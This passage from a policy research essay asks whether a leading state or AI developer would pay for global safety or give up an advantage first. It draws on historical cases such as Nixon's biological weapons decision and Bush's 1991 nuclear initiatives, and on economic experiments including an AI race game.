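The Energy Department planned to spend $639 million between January 2014 and September 2019 on removing 1,029 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium and converting 27 foreign reactors to safer fuel. These figures come from the trade publication Exchange Monitor's coverage of GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. That is about $111 million a year. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for the work, had a budget of more than $11 billion a year, so the work took up 1 percent or less of it. The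 wider effort to secure nuclear material around the world has no equally clear total for all its years, and GAO criticised the government for leaving its overall cost unclear.

Others contributed too. Rich countries pay a fee when they return American fuel, and Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked with the United States on the Russian fuel, as Bellona's *Germany wants independence from Russian nuclear fuel, using Rosatom as a bridge* explains. The countries with the reactors also had to agree. In 2004 GAO found that 14 of the 20 foreign reactors using American highly enriched fuel had no plans to convert. Their operators already had enough fuel, and they either didn't want to pay for conversion or couldn't afford it.

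The private gain was again American security. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *GTRI* (2008) reported that in under five years the programme had removed enough highly enriched uranium for more than 40 bombs. The United States was also reducing a danger it had helped create by exporting the fuel.

The United States gave up no military advantage by helping to send weapons-usable uranium to Russia, its old enemy, under this programme, because Russia already had hundreds of tonnes of it. The United States also kept its own military stockpile out of the programme. It limited its spending too, and eight research reactors in the United States had not converted because the Energy Department hadn't provided the funds.

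### How far the cases support solo provision

| Case | American spending | Share of a relevant budget | Other contributors | Position given up | Private gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid search and DART | $1.6 billion for NEO Surveyor and $324.5 million for DART | All planetary defence was 0.73% of NASA's budget in 2019 | European and Italian space agencies, observers in about 30 countries | None of any importance | Own safety, targets for astronauts, local jobs, new technology |
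| Smallpox eradication | $25.0 million, 1967–1979 | 1.3% a year of what the US spent on its own smallpox protection in 1968 | Affected countries, Soviet Union, Sweden and others | None | An end to the cost of vaccination |
| Cooperative Threat Reduction | Roughly $5 billion, 1992–2004 | 0.1–0.2% of the defence budget | Recipient countries | Probably a little, where aid replaced Russian spending | Fewer missiles and loose weapons |
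| Uranium removal | $639 million planned, 2014–2019 | 1% or less of the responsible agency's budget | Russia, International Atomic Energy Agency, countries with reactors | None | Less material for terrorists' bombs |

The spending was modest, with no share much above 1 percent, even of budgets far smaller than the whole federal budget. The cases are therefore limited evidence about expensive protection, as well as about strategic restraint. In January 2001 an Energy Department task force called the risk of Russian nuclear weapons and materials reaching terrorists or hostile states the country's most urgent unmet security threat. It recommended spending $30 billion over ten years, or $3 billion a year, to prevent this. Actual spending across three departments rose to a little over $1 billion a year. So the United States paid more when it was more worried, but far less than its own experts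 recommended.

The word "alone" is less accurate, because paying for the work was not always enough to provide the protection. The United States could build an asteroid telescope without anyone's permission, but in the other three cases it needed foreign governments to open their villages, military bases or reactors.

When the private gain is the payer's own share of the protection, as with loose nuclear weapons, it supports the theory of solo provision, which predicts that a country will pay if its own safety is worth the price. Jobs in Maryland help to explain why Congress funded DART, but they give no reason to expect funding for protection that brings no such jobs. Smallpox is an intermediate case because the savings came from the protection itself but were predictable sums in an annual budget, whereas most of the benefit of preventing a rare catastrophe is a lower chance of something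 that may never happen. Asteroid defence is the purest example of that kind of benefit, and for years it received the least money relative to its task.

Apart from the smallpox campaign and the early asteroid searches, almost all of this spending came after the Cold War, and for much of that period the United States had no close military competitor. With such a lead, it could fund a weakened rival's security guards at little risk to itself. It might have been less willing in 1983, when the Soviet Union could have used any savings to become a more serious threat.

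### The programmes that never started

A more basic problem with using these cases as evidence is that governments chose which programmes to begin, and they may have avoided the ones that would have weakened their strategic position.

Suppose there are 100 ways to protect the world. Fifty would cost only money, and the other 50 would also give a rival an advantage. If officials consider only the first 50 and adopt 20 of them, a historian will later find 20 programmes, none of which helped a rival. The historian would find the same 20 if officials had considered all 100 and rejected every measure that helped a rival. The lack of such measures in the record therefore doesn't show that states refuse to give up an advantage, nor does it suggest that they would.

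Rejected proposals would be better evidence, and Threat Reduction had a few. Congress banned the use of the program's money for converting Russian weapons factories to civilian work, partly because some members thought this would subsidise the Russian defence industry. Congress also refused for two years to pay for a plant to destroy Russian chemical weapons. The House had argued that those weapons were no direct threat to the United States, and it later wanted other countries to help pay. So Congress seems to have rejected some projects because they might help a rival, and others because they did too little for Americans.

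These decisions don't amount to a general refusal. Congress also banned spending on housing for retired Soviet officers and on cleaning up old bases, mainly because critics said the money would be better spent at home. It kept paying to destroy missiles even though critics made the same argument about subsidising Russia. A small, disputed strategic disadvantage was evidently not enough to stop a programme that destroyed weapons aimed at the United States. Officials may never draft proposals they are sure a legislature would reject, so even a complete list of rejections would omit those proposals.

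The choice of precedents can be biased too. Smallpox eradication is a famous success, but between 1956 and 1979 donors also gave the World Health Organization $33.7 million for a campaign to eradicate malaria, which failed. Some aid agencies then adopted policies against funding any further eradication effort. Anyone who counts smallpox and leaves out malaria will overestimate how reliably this kind of spending protects the world and how willing donors are to try again.

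Finding out whether states will sacrifice position as well as money requires looking at cases where they gave up something their rivals could still use, such as the unilateral arms reductions at the end of the Cold War.

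## The historical record of giving up weapons or technology first

Between 1969 and 2022, the United States held back from a weapon or technology five times before its rivals had agreed to do the same, and the Soviet Union did so once. In all six cases, rivals were free to keep what the first state gave up, so these cases are a better guide than telescopes and vaccines to what might happen if a leader in AI slowed down.

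### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. Over the next few years the country destroyed its stockpiles, converted its factories and kept only defensive research. The Soviet Union, whose own programme dated from 1928, had not promised to do the same.

Officials thought they were losing very little. In a now-declassified paper for a meeting that October, the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, summarised a review of the weapons. They described biological agents as unreliable and hard to confine to a target. A country might take a long time to notice a biological attack, so retaliating in kind would come too late, and in an all-out nuclear war germs would probably add nothing. Lethal biological weapons therefore had "no clearly defined military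 utility". Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep only defensive research.

The same paper covered chemical weapons, of which the United States had about 30,000 tons. The Soviet Union was stronger in chemical weapons in Europe, and the Defense Secretary's office recommended keeping enough to retaliate. Nixon kept them and promised only not to use them first. The staff also considered tear gas, which American troops were using in Vietnam together with lethal weapons. They wrote that this had made it easier to kill the enemy with fewer American casualties, and the troops went on using it. Of the three kinds of weapon in the review, Nixon gave up only the kind that officials thought had no use.

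The United States may also have gained something from the change. The staff noted that biological agents were cheap and that almost any industrial country could make them. A rich country with thousands of nuclear weapons has good reason to want other countries to think that biological weapons aren't worth developing.

### The Soviet Union expands its programme

Britain, which had also given up its biological weapons, proposed a treaty banning them everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the two countries removed the research ban and site inspections that Britain had proposed. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

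A few months earlier, at the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership had secretly approved a massive expansion of its own programme. It grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight of the plants were kept in reserve, and together those plants could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

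The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program after the United States ended its own, but the order of events doesn't establish that the American decision caused the expansion. If it did, leakage was above 100 percent. The Soviet decision papers are still secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reconstructed the reasons mostly from scientists' interviews and memoirs, and those scientists were too junior to have attended the meetings where the decisions were made.

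American restraint played a small part in this reconstruction. Leading Soviet biologists wanted money for genetic engineering, in which their country was far behind, and knew that the leadership would pay more readily for weapons than for science. Generals were used to copying whatever new technology the Americans had. The old programme's organisation could be expanded, with the civilian biotechnology industry as a cover story. Military planners also thought the weapons could be decisive in some kinds of war with the United States or China.

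Zilinskas also described a group in the Soviet defence ministry that thought biological weapons were ineffective and, given the country's growing nuclear strength, unnecessary. He suggested that Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the programme, probably replied that the Americans had lied and had moved their work to companies and universities. If Zilinskas is right, the group lost the argument because its opponents didn't believe the Americans had given up their weapons programme.

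American agencies made the restraint harder to believe. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969, without telling the rest of the government, they used a double agent to suggest that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year.

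Historians have given different accounts of how much the deception mattered. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a 2012 book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who thought the deception might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that it hadn't affected the decision. He noted that Soviet leadership papers never mention the deception, but this is weak evidence because those papers date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision.

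American restraint most likely neither caused the expansion nor prevented it. An open American programme would have given Smirnov a better argument than an imaginary one did. But other countries' restraint probably made cheating more attractive, because a country that believes the danger has passed will spend less on defending itself. Zilinskas wrote that the Soviet military hoped to gain from having weapons that nobody else knew about and so could not defend against.

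Some of the added danger fell on countries other than the one that had held back. Soviet bombers carrying the weapons could reach Europe and China, but according to Leitenberg they could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska.

### Gorbachev answers in eight days

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced the first of the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. The United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,000 weapons in all. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battle on land or at sea, from its ships and attack submarines. Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer.

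The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, replied on 5 October. The US Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) estimated that the Soviet Union had 7,500 to 15,000 tactical warheads and that Gorbachev had promised to destroy 4,000 to 9,000 of them. Another 1,300 to 2,800 would go from the navy into central storage. Gorbachev offered to go further if the United States did too.

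The analysts did not think his main motive was military. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and its warheads were in 146 places, about 40 percent of them outside Russia. Soviet officials were already worried about who would control the warheads, and the American offer gave them a reason to collect the weapons. Both sides' weapons had also lost much of their purpose. Soviet planners had meant theirs for an offensive deep into Western Europe, but the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in Eastern Europe, had dissolved that summer. Bush had said in his speech that a surprise Soviet invasion of Western Europe was no longer a realistic threat.

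Gorbachev was also an unusually willing partner. Bush moved first in September 1991, but according to the National Security Archive (2016), a research group that publishes declassified documents, he was taking up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier.

Gorbachev did give up something of value. The Soviet Union had far more ground-based tactical weapons than the West, and its negotiators had hoped to trade that surplus for cuts in Western aircraft. He gave up the surplus without getting those cuts.

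The initiatives reduced the risk of theft and of a local commander losing control of a warhead. All the Soviet weapons reportedly reached Russia safely. But the United States has alleged that Russia did not destroy everything it had promised to, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. Each side also kept thousands of long-range weapons, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* points out, so either could still destroy the other.

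Gorbachev behaved very differently over biological weapons at nearly the same time. A Soviet laboratory director defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the secret programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and senior officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister about it as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, though Leitenberg found proof in Soviet papers that he knew about it. The same leader was in charge in both cases, so the different outcomes can't simply be due to one Soviet leader being more cooperative than another. Gorbachev had his own urgent reason to make the nuclear cuts, and he could present them as statesmanship. To close the biological programme openly, he would have had to admit that his country had been breaking a treaty since 1975, and defy his generals when he was politically weak.

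### Plutonium, spray cans, nuclear tests and satellites

*Reprocessing* separates plutonium from spent nuclear fuel so that reactors can use it again, but the separated plutonium can also be used in bombs. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States and refused federal money for a nearly finished plant in South Carolina, though the country continued to separate plutonium for its own weapons. Keeny recalled in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)* that reprocessing was then widely considered indispensable to cheap and plentiful nuclear power. Carter said American experience had shown that nuclear power could be economic without it.

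Carter hoped to set an example, according to an essay published by PBS, but the main countries with reprocessing plans, France, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union, all continued. Britain approved a large new plant the next year. France did cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan in 1978, but under direct American pressure, so the cancellation is weak evidence that Carter's example worked. Ronald Reagan reversed the policy in 1981, but the commercial industry still didn't return. In *Tribute to Jimmy Carter*, Clements (2024) attributes this to financial and technical obstacles. Clements runs a group that campaigns against reprocessing, but the industry's failure to return does suggest that Carter had given up less than his critics believed.

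The ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in aerosols was the only case with no military side. CFCs were the propellant in most American spray cans, and in 1974 two chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer. In 1978 American regulators banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans, which had accounted for about half of the country's CFC use. The regulators called these uses non-essential, and manufacturers had cheap substitutes. CFCs were still allowed in refrigerators and air conditioners, for which substitutes were harder to find. Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar bans, while the European Community agreed only to cut its use of CFCs in aerosols by 30 percent. World production of CFCs fell for a few years, but other uses were growing, and by the mid-1980s production was back near its old peak. The Montreal Protocol later brought it down permanently.

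Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration refused, saying that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and to develop new ones, and that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of its own. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, but resumed testing in February 1987, after the United States had carried out more than 20 tests. The moratorium still had some benefit, because he let American scientists place seismometers near the main Soviet test site, which helped to show that each side could check on the other. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, Congress halted American tests.

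The most recent case began with a Russian missile test in November 2021, which blew up an old satellite and left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of this kind. It kept the missiles, and it had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite. It also had more satellites to lose to debris than any other country. By late 2023 more than 30 other countries had made the same promise, but not Russia or China, the two countries that most worried the United States.

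| Case | What the state gave up | How officials valued it | Could the state reverse the step? | Did rivals follow? | What happened to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (US, 1969) | Offensive programme and stockpiles | Almost no military use | Yes, over some years | No. The Soviet Union signed a treaty and secretly expanded | Rose, because of the Soviet programme |
| Plutonium reprocessing (US, 1977) | Commercial reprocessing | Unnecessary, according to Carter; vital, according to conventional wisdom | Yes, and Reagan did | Not the main ones | Little clear effect from the example |
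| CFC aerosols (US, 1978) | About half of national CFC use | Non-essential | Yes | A few countries fully, the European Community partly | Fell, then rose again |
| Nuclear tests (Soviet Union, 1985–87) | Eighteen months of testing | Probably some value, less after a recent series | Yes, and Gorbachev did | No | Little immediate change |
| Tactical nuclear weapons (US, 1991) | Ground-launched weapons, and deployment at sea | Little use after the Warsaw Pact collapsed | Partly, since new warheads take years to build | Yes, within eight days, though perhaps not completely | Fell, mainly for theft and loss of control |
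| Anti-satellite missile tests (US, 2022) | Tests that destroy a satellite | Little, since the missile already worked | Yes, at once | Many countries, but not Russia or China | Little change while Russia and China can still test |

Five of the cases had a clear rival or target, counting the countries with reprocessing plans as Carter's target. The main rival followed promptly in only one of the five, but no rival seems to have gained a decisive advantage in any of them. The lack of a decisive advantage may just reflect what the states chose to give up.

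### Do states give up only what they value little?

The simplest explanation of the record is that states give up things they don't much want. This fits the table, but it can easily become circular. If the only evidence that a weapon had little value is that a state gave it up, no case could count against the explanation. A fair test needs evidence of what officials believed before they decided, preferably from people who weren't trying to win public support for the decision.

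The 1969 review is the best evidence of this kind. In a secret paper written before Nixon's announcement, officials judged biological weapons useless and defended the chemical weapons that he kept. In the other cases, the state similarly gave up one thing and kept a related one that it valued more. Carter kept military plutonium, American regulators allowed CFCs in refrigerators, and Bush kept the long-range missiles.

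The reprocessing case fits less well. Carter's predecessor, Gerald Ford, said in 1976 that avoiding the spread of nuclear weapons must take precedence over economic interests. So two presidents from different parties were willing, at least in principle, to give up some commercial benefit for safety. Carter's remark that the country could manage without reprocessing is weaker evidence of low value than the secret review, since any president who gives something up will want to say that it won't be missed. The Soviet test moratorium is another partial exception, because Gorbachev kept it going for over a year after it was clear that the Americans would not join.

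Governments don't always show restraint with weapons of low value, either. Some Soviet officers thought as little of biological weapons as the Americans did, but their government expanded its programme anyway. A weapon's value depends on what else a country has and on who in the government is asked. American officials could dismiss biological weapons partly because they had a substitute in nuclear weapons, which could do more damage more reliably.

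A weaker version of the explanation still holds. States have given up things of some value, but only when they thought the loss would leave their position against their rivals roughly unchanged. The restraint condition from the theory section shows why such cases are a poor guide to those where a state would lose much more. If restraint in the worked example had cost $5 billion instead of $200 billion, it would have been worthwhile at any leakage below 99 percent, rather than 60 percent. A state that loses almost nothing by holding back can do so even if it expects its rivals to carry on, so we can infer almost nothing from its restraint about whether it would give up something much more valuable.

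### Looking for a leader that gave up something decisive

No state in the six cases gave up something that its leaders believed would decide a contest with a rival. The obvious candidates from outside the table aren't clear examples either.

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand control of atomic energy to an international authority. But under this proposal, the Baruch Plan, it would have given up its bombs only after an inspection system was in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the United States went on building bombs.

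South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990. This was a real sacrifice, but the country had no nuclear rival in the region, and the threat that had worried it most was fading as Cuban troops left Angola. Its white government also expected to lose power and may not have wanted its successor to have the bombs.

Gorbachev came closer in December 1988, when he told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union, without asking for anything in return. Superiority in tanks was central to Soviet plans for a war in Europe. But the Warsaw Pact would still have had many more tanks than NATO after the cuts, the Soviet economy badly needed the money, and nuclear weapons protected the country from invasion.

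The most useful case may be the hydrogen bomb, where the leader considered restraint and rejected it. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials debated whether to build this much more powerful weapon. A committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised against it, and some members hoped that an American promise not to build it would persuade others to promise the same. President Harry Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead. His advisers feared what would happen if only the Soviet Union had the weapon. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen an American pause as a trick or a sign of weakness. If so, leakage would have been high, and Truman was probably right to expect it.

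One rejected proposal doesn't prove that leading states always refuse. There are only a handful of cases to judge from, because very few countries have ever held a weapon or technology that they thought decisive and that a rival could soon match. Still, there is no clear precedent for a leading state giving up a decisive advantage alone.

### How frontier AI compares

AI differs from most of the six cases in how valuable it is, how easily a rival could cheat, and how fast the rival could gain by doing so.

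Advanced AI differs from these earlier cases mainly in its value. Nixon's officials could find no use for biological weapons, but governments can find many for advanced AI, including cyberattacks, intelligence work and weapons design. It is also the main product of several very large companies, whereas spray cans were a minor product for the chemical industry. A developer that pauses keeps its existing models and gives up only the improvement it would have made in the meantime. But if its investors and government are paying for that improvement, it is a lot to give up, and it has no obvious substitute.

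Some narrow uses of AI may fit the historical pattern because they are worth so little or seem so dangerous. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed the same principle. Military leaders have little desire to let AI decide whether to start a nuclear war, so these commitments resemble the biological weapons decision more than they resemble a pause in AI development.

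Cheating on AI limits would probably be harder to detect than cheating in most of the historical cases. Seismometers pick up all but the smallest nuclear tests, and a destroyed satellite leaves debris that many countries can track. But the Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons programme for nearly two decades behind a civilian industry that made medicines and food supplements. AI falls between these extremes. The largest training runs need a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can find the buildings, but they can't tell whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. Improvements made after the main training need less computing power and are even harder to spot. A company can also use a new model internally for months without announcing it.

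The nuclear initiatives show that countries can sometimes accept uncertainty about whether the other side has kept its promises. American analysts didn't know the number of Soviet tactical warheads to within a factor of two, so they could hardly have checked that the Soviets had removed all the ones they promised to. Bush could accept that because a few thousand hidden artillery shells would not have let the Soviet Union win a war. A hidden AI model might matter far more if it were well ahead of everyone else's.

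Giving up an advantage first is riskier when the contest moves quickly. Nearly twenty years after the Soviet Union began expanding its biological programme, it had tested 13 agents for use as weapons, but its stockpile still consisted of older strains that had not been genetically modified. During the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests, eighteen months of American testing did not noticeably change the balance between the two countries. In such slow contests, a state can hold back, watch what its rival does and change its mind before it has lost much. An AI developer with a lead of a few months doesn't have that time, and may lose it before learning whether the others have followed.

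An AI developer that pauses training can restart as soon as its chips are free, but it can't recover the time it lost. Gorbachev could resume nuclear testing in 1987 and be roughly where he would have been anyway, because his warheads still worked and the Americans had not made them obsolete. An AI developer that resumed training after a similar delay would probably have been overtaken by its rivals.

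## Experiments in which people pay or hold back

Governments chose what to give up and when, so researchers can't use the historical cases to separate the effect of holding back from everything else that was happening. In an experiment, they can give two groups the same incentives, ask one to pay and the other to refrain from taking, and compare the results.

### Giving and refraining from taking

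Andreoni (1995), in *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle*, had 80 students play a game in groups of five. In each of ten rounds, every player divided 60 tokens between a private investment and a group investment. A private token earned its owner one cent, while a group token earned half a cent for each of the five players. A group token therefore earned the group 2.5 cents in total, but a selfish player would put every token in the private investment. The students changed groups after every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

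In Andreoni's experiment, half the students read instructions that described tokens put into the group investment as a benefit to others. The other half read that each token invested privately would cost every other player half a cent, and they received an automatic 120 cents a round to make up the difference. The same choices paid the same amount under both descriptions. Yet students who read about benefits put 34 percent of their tokens into the group investment, compared with 16 percent for those who read about harm. By the last round, the figures had fallen to 21 percent and 1 percent. Confusion doesn't explain the gap, since only one student failed a test on the incentives afterwards. Andreoni concluded that people get more satisfaction from helping others than from avoiding harm to them.

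*Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons* (Gächter, Kölle and Quercia, 2017) changed the players' starting point, whereas Andreoni changed only the description. This is closer to the difference between buying a telescope and not building a weapon. In one version, four players had 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into an empty pool. In the other, the pool already held 80 tokens and each player could take out up to 20. A token was worth 1 to whoever held it, or 0.4 to each of the four players if it was in the pool. In both versions, each player earned 32 if everyone cooperated fully and 20 if nobody did.

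When 288 students made this decision once, the pool ended up with an average of 32.6 tokens if it depended on giving and 23.8 if it depended on not taking. Other students played 27 rounds, some in the same group throughout and others in a new group each round. Staying in the same group raised the average pool from 8.2 to 16.9 tokens when it depended on giving, but only from 7.0 to 10.6 when it depended on not taking, and the second increase could be due to chance. This gives less reason to hope that AI developers will learn restraint simply by dealing with each other for years.

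The researchers traced the gap to reciprocity. Each student also stated what they would do for every possible average choice by the others. In the giving version, 64 percent were *conditional cooperators*, who do more when others do more, compared with 42 percent in the taking version. People seem to give others less credit for leaving something alone than for contributing. The gap nearly disappeared when players could spend 1 unit to cut another player's earnings by 3, with pools averaging 44.1 tokens in the giving version and 43.1 in the taking version. So people did hold back when others could punish them for taking, but a company has no comparably cheap and lawful way to punish a rival.

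The result has held up in a different population. In Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2022), *Preferences and Perceptions in Provision and Maintenance Public Goods*, 704 American online workers cooperated with 52 percent of their tokens in the giving version and 39 percent in the taking version. But of ten earlier studies that Gächter and colleagues cited in 2017, four found more cooperation in giving, one found more in taking, and five found no clear difference. The team drew 1,000 simulated experiments of typical size from its own data, and cooperation was lower in the taking version in 70 percent of them. A real but moderate effect could therefore produce mixed results, but the simulation used only one team's participants, so it can't confirm that this is why the earlier studies differed.

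Some evidence points the other way. *Taking games* (Flage, 2025) combined 39 experiments in which one person, the "dictator", divides money with somebody who has no say. Dictators were more generous when they could take money from the other person than when they could give it. So people aren't generally reluctant to hold back. The results may differ because a dictator isn't waiting to see whether anyone else cooperates, so the weaker reciprocity that Gächter's team found can't affect the choice. A leader that pauses regardless of what its rivals do isn't waiting for cooperation either, but its rivals can respond.

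Players in these games could not overtake one another. The experiments suggest that holding back can be harder than paying even without that risk, but they can't measure how much harder holding back becomes when it would let a rival take the lead.

### When a group must reach a threshold

Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed a game in 2008 in which six students had €40 each and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they all lost the rest of their money with a probability they knew in advance. If everyone paid a fair share of €20, each player kept €20 for certain. If nobody paid, a player would keep an average of €4 when the probability of loss was 90 percent, €20 when it was 50 percent and €36 when it was 10 percent.

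Five of ten groups reached the target when the probability was 90 percent, one of ten when it was 50 percent, and none when it was 10 percent. The players responded to the danger, but half the groups failed even when reaching the target was worth five times as much to them as paying nothing. No player had enough money to save the group alone, so the game is better evidence about how people share a burden than about how one person acts when able to protect everyone.

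In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when people don't know how much they must contribute to avoid a large loss. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips for 10 cents each and ten more for €1 each. Every chip earned 5 cents for each member of the group, but if the group bought too few, everyone suffered the loss. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

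| Chips needed | Loss to each player | Average number of chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

When the players knew that they needed 150 chips, each could work out that a fair share was 15, which cost €6. If the other nine bought 15 each, the group had 135 and needed the last player's 15. A last player who bought none would save €6 but lose €15, so it was in each player's interest to keep their promise if they expected the others to keep theirs.

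When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, no single chip was decisive. Within that range, one more chip cut the probability of disaster by 1 percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to its buyer. Adding the 5 cents that every chip earned, the buyer gained 20 cents and the group as a whole gained €2. But the chip cost €1, so each player did better by leaving it to somebody else. (The cheap chips could only bring the group to 100, where the range began.)

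When the students knew the threshold, 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when they didn't, about four in five bought fewer. The unknown threshold is probably the better comparison for AI, because nobody knows how capable an AI system must be, or how careless its developers, before it causes a catastrophe. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm in the experiment, but even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than the cost of a fair share, so the experiment didn't test the position of someone who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe at all.

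A threshold helps groups succeed only if they know it quite precisely. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range in which the threshold could fall. No group succeeded when the range was 140 to 160, and four of ten did when it was 145 to 155.

Uncertainty reduced contributions less in a version with repeated decisions. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a game much like Milinski's over ten rounds. Nine of ten groups reached a known threshold of $120. When the threshold was a random amount between $0 and $240, only three of ten groups paid in $120 or more. Average contributions fell only from $119 to $101, whereas the number of chips contributed in the earlier experiment had roughly halved.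 One likely reason is that every dollar now reduced the risk, while the first 100 chips had not. Most people were far more cooperative than purely selfish players, who should have contributed about $11 in total.

Halfway through, Hurlstone's team also gave some groups a warning that narrowed the range to between $108 and $132. Their contributions clearly rose, and seven of ten groups reached $120. Better tests for dangerous AI capabilities might have a similar effect on developers, if precise enough.

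Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues that comes closer to the position of a leader. For the first three rounds, a computer made three of the six players contribute the maximum and the other three contribute nothing, which left those who contributed nothing richer. When the players could choose for themselves, the richer ones still contributed much less than the poorer ones, even though they could afford more. Letting players announce pledges changed this, because the richer ones could signal that they would make up the difference.

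### An AI race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran the experiment closest to AI development, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing one other company to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the opponent did. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

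The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game. Players who tied faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

Unsafe was tempting because a player could gain by choosing it while the other stayed with Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins outright with a 10 percent risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 units. But if both players choose Unsafe every time, each can expect only about 7.

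The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the share of Unsafe choices was 56 percent in both. They also expected a person's appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, and it didn't. The share rose to 64 percent when the maximum risk was 10 percent. However, the researchers added that version later, and 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two, so the higher share may also reflect differences between the groups of players.

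When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was imitation. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The researchers didn't control what opponents chose, so this could partly reflect the earlier history of the race.

They also found that players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. This is the finding in the paper's title, but the evidence for it is weak. It was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113), which differed in whether they accounted for a player's first move. Both estimates apply to rounds right after both players had chosen Safe. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those further ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.

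The game's rules may also explain some of the pattern. Losers could not suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and collect the extra 1.4 units without risk. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, would harm the developer in second place too.

Choosing Safe also did not protect anyone else, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The game therefore tests whether people will risk their own winnings to get ahead, which many did, and not whether a leader will give up an advantage to protect everyone. If a setback also hurt others, people might be more careful to avoid harming them, or less careful because they would bear only part of the loss.

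### From players to governments and companies

These games are good for testing how a rule changes what individuals do, because researchers can change one rule and keep the others fixed. The results have some relevance to AI, since a handful of people lead the most important companies, and they may imitate or resent a rival much as a student would. But Gächter's students earned only about £20 on average, and the prize in the AI race game was £2. Nobody knows whether people with billions of dollars and their own lives at stake would be more cautious or more competitive.

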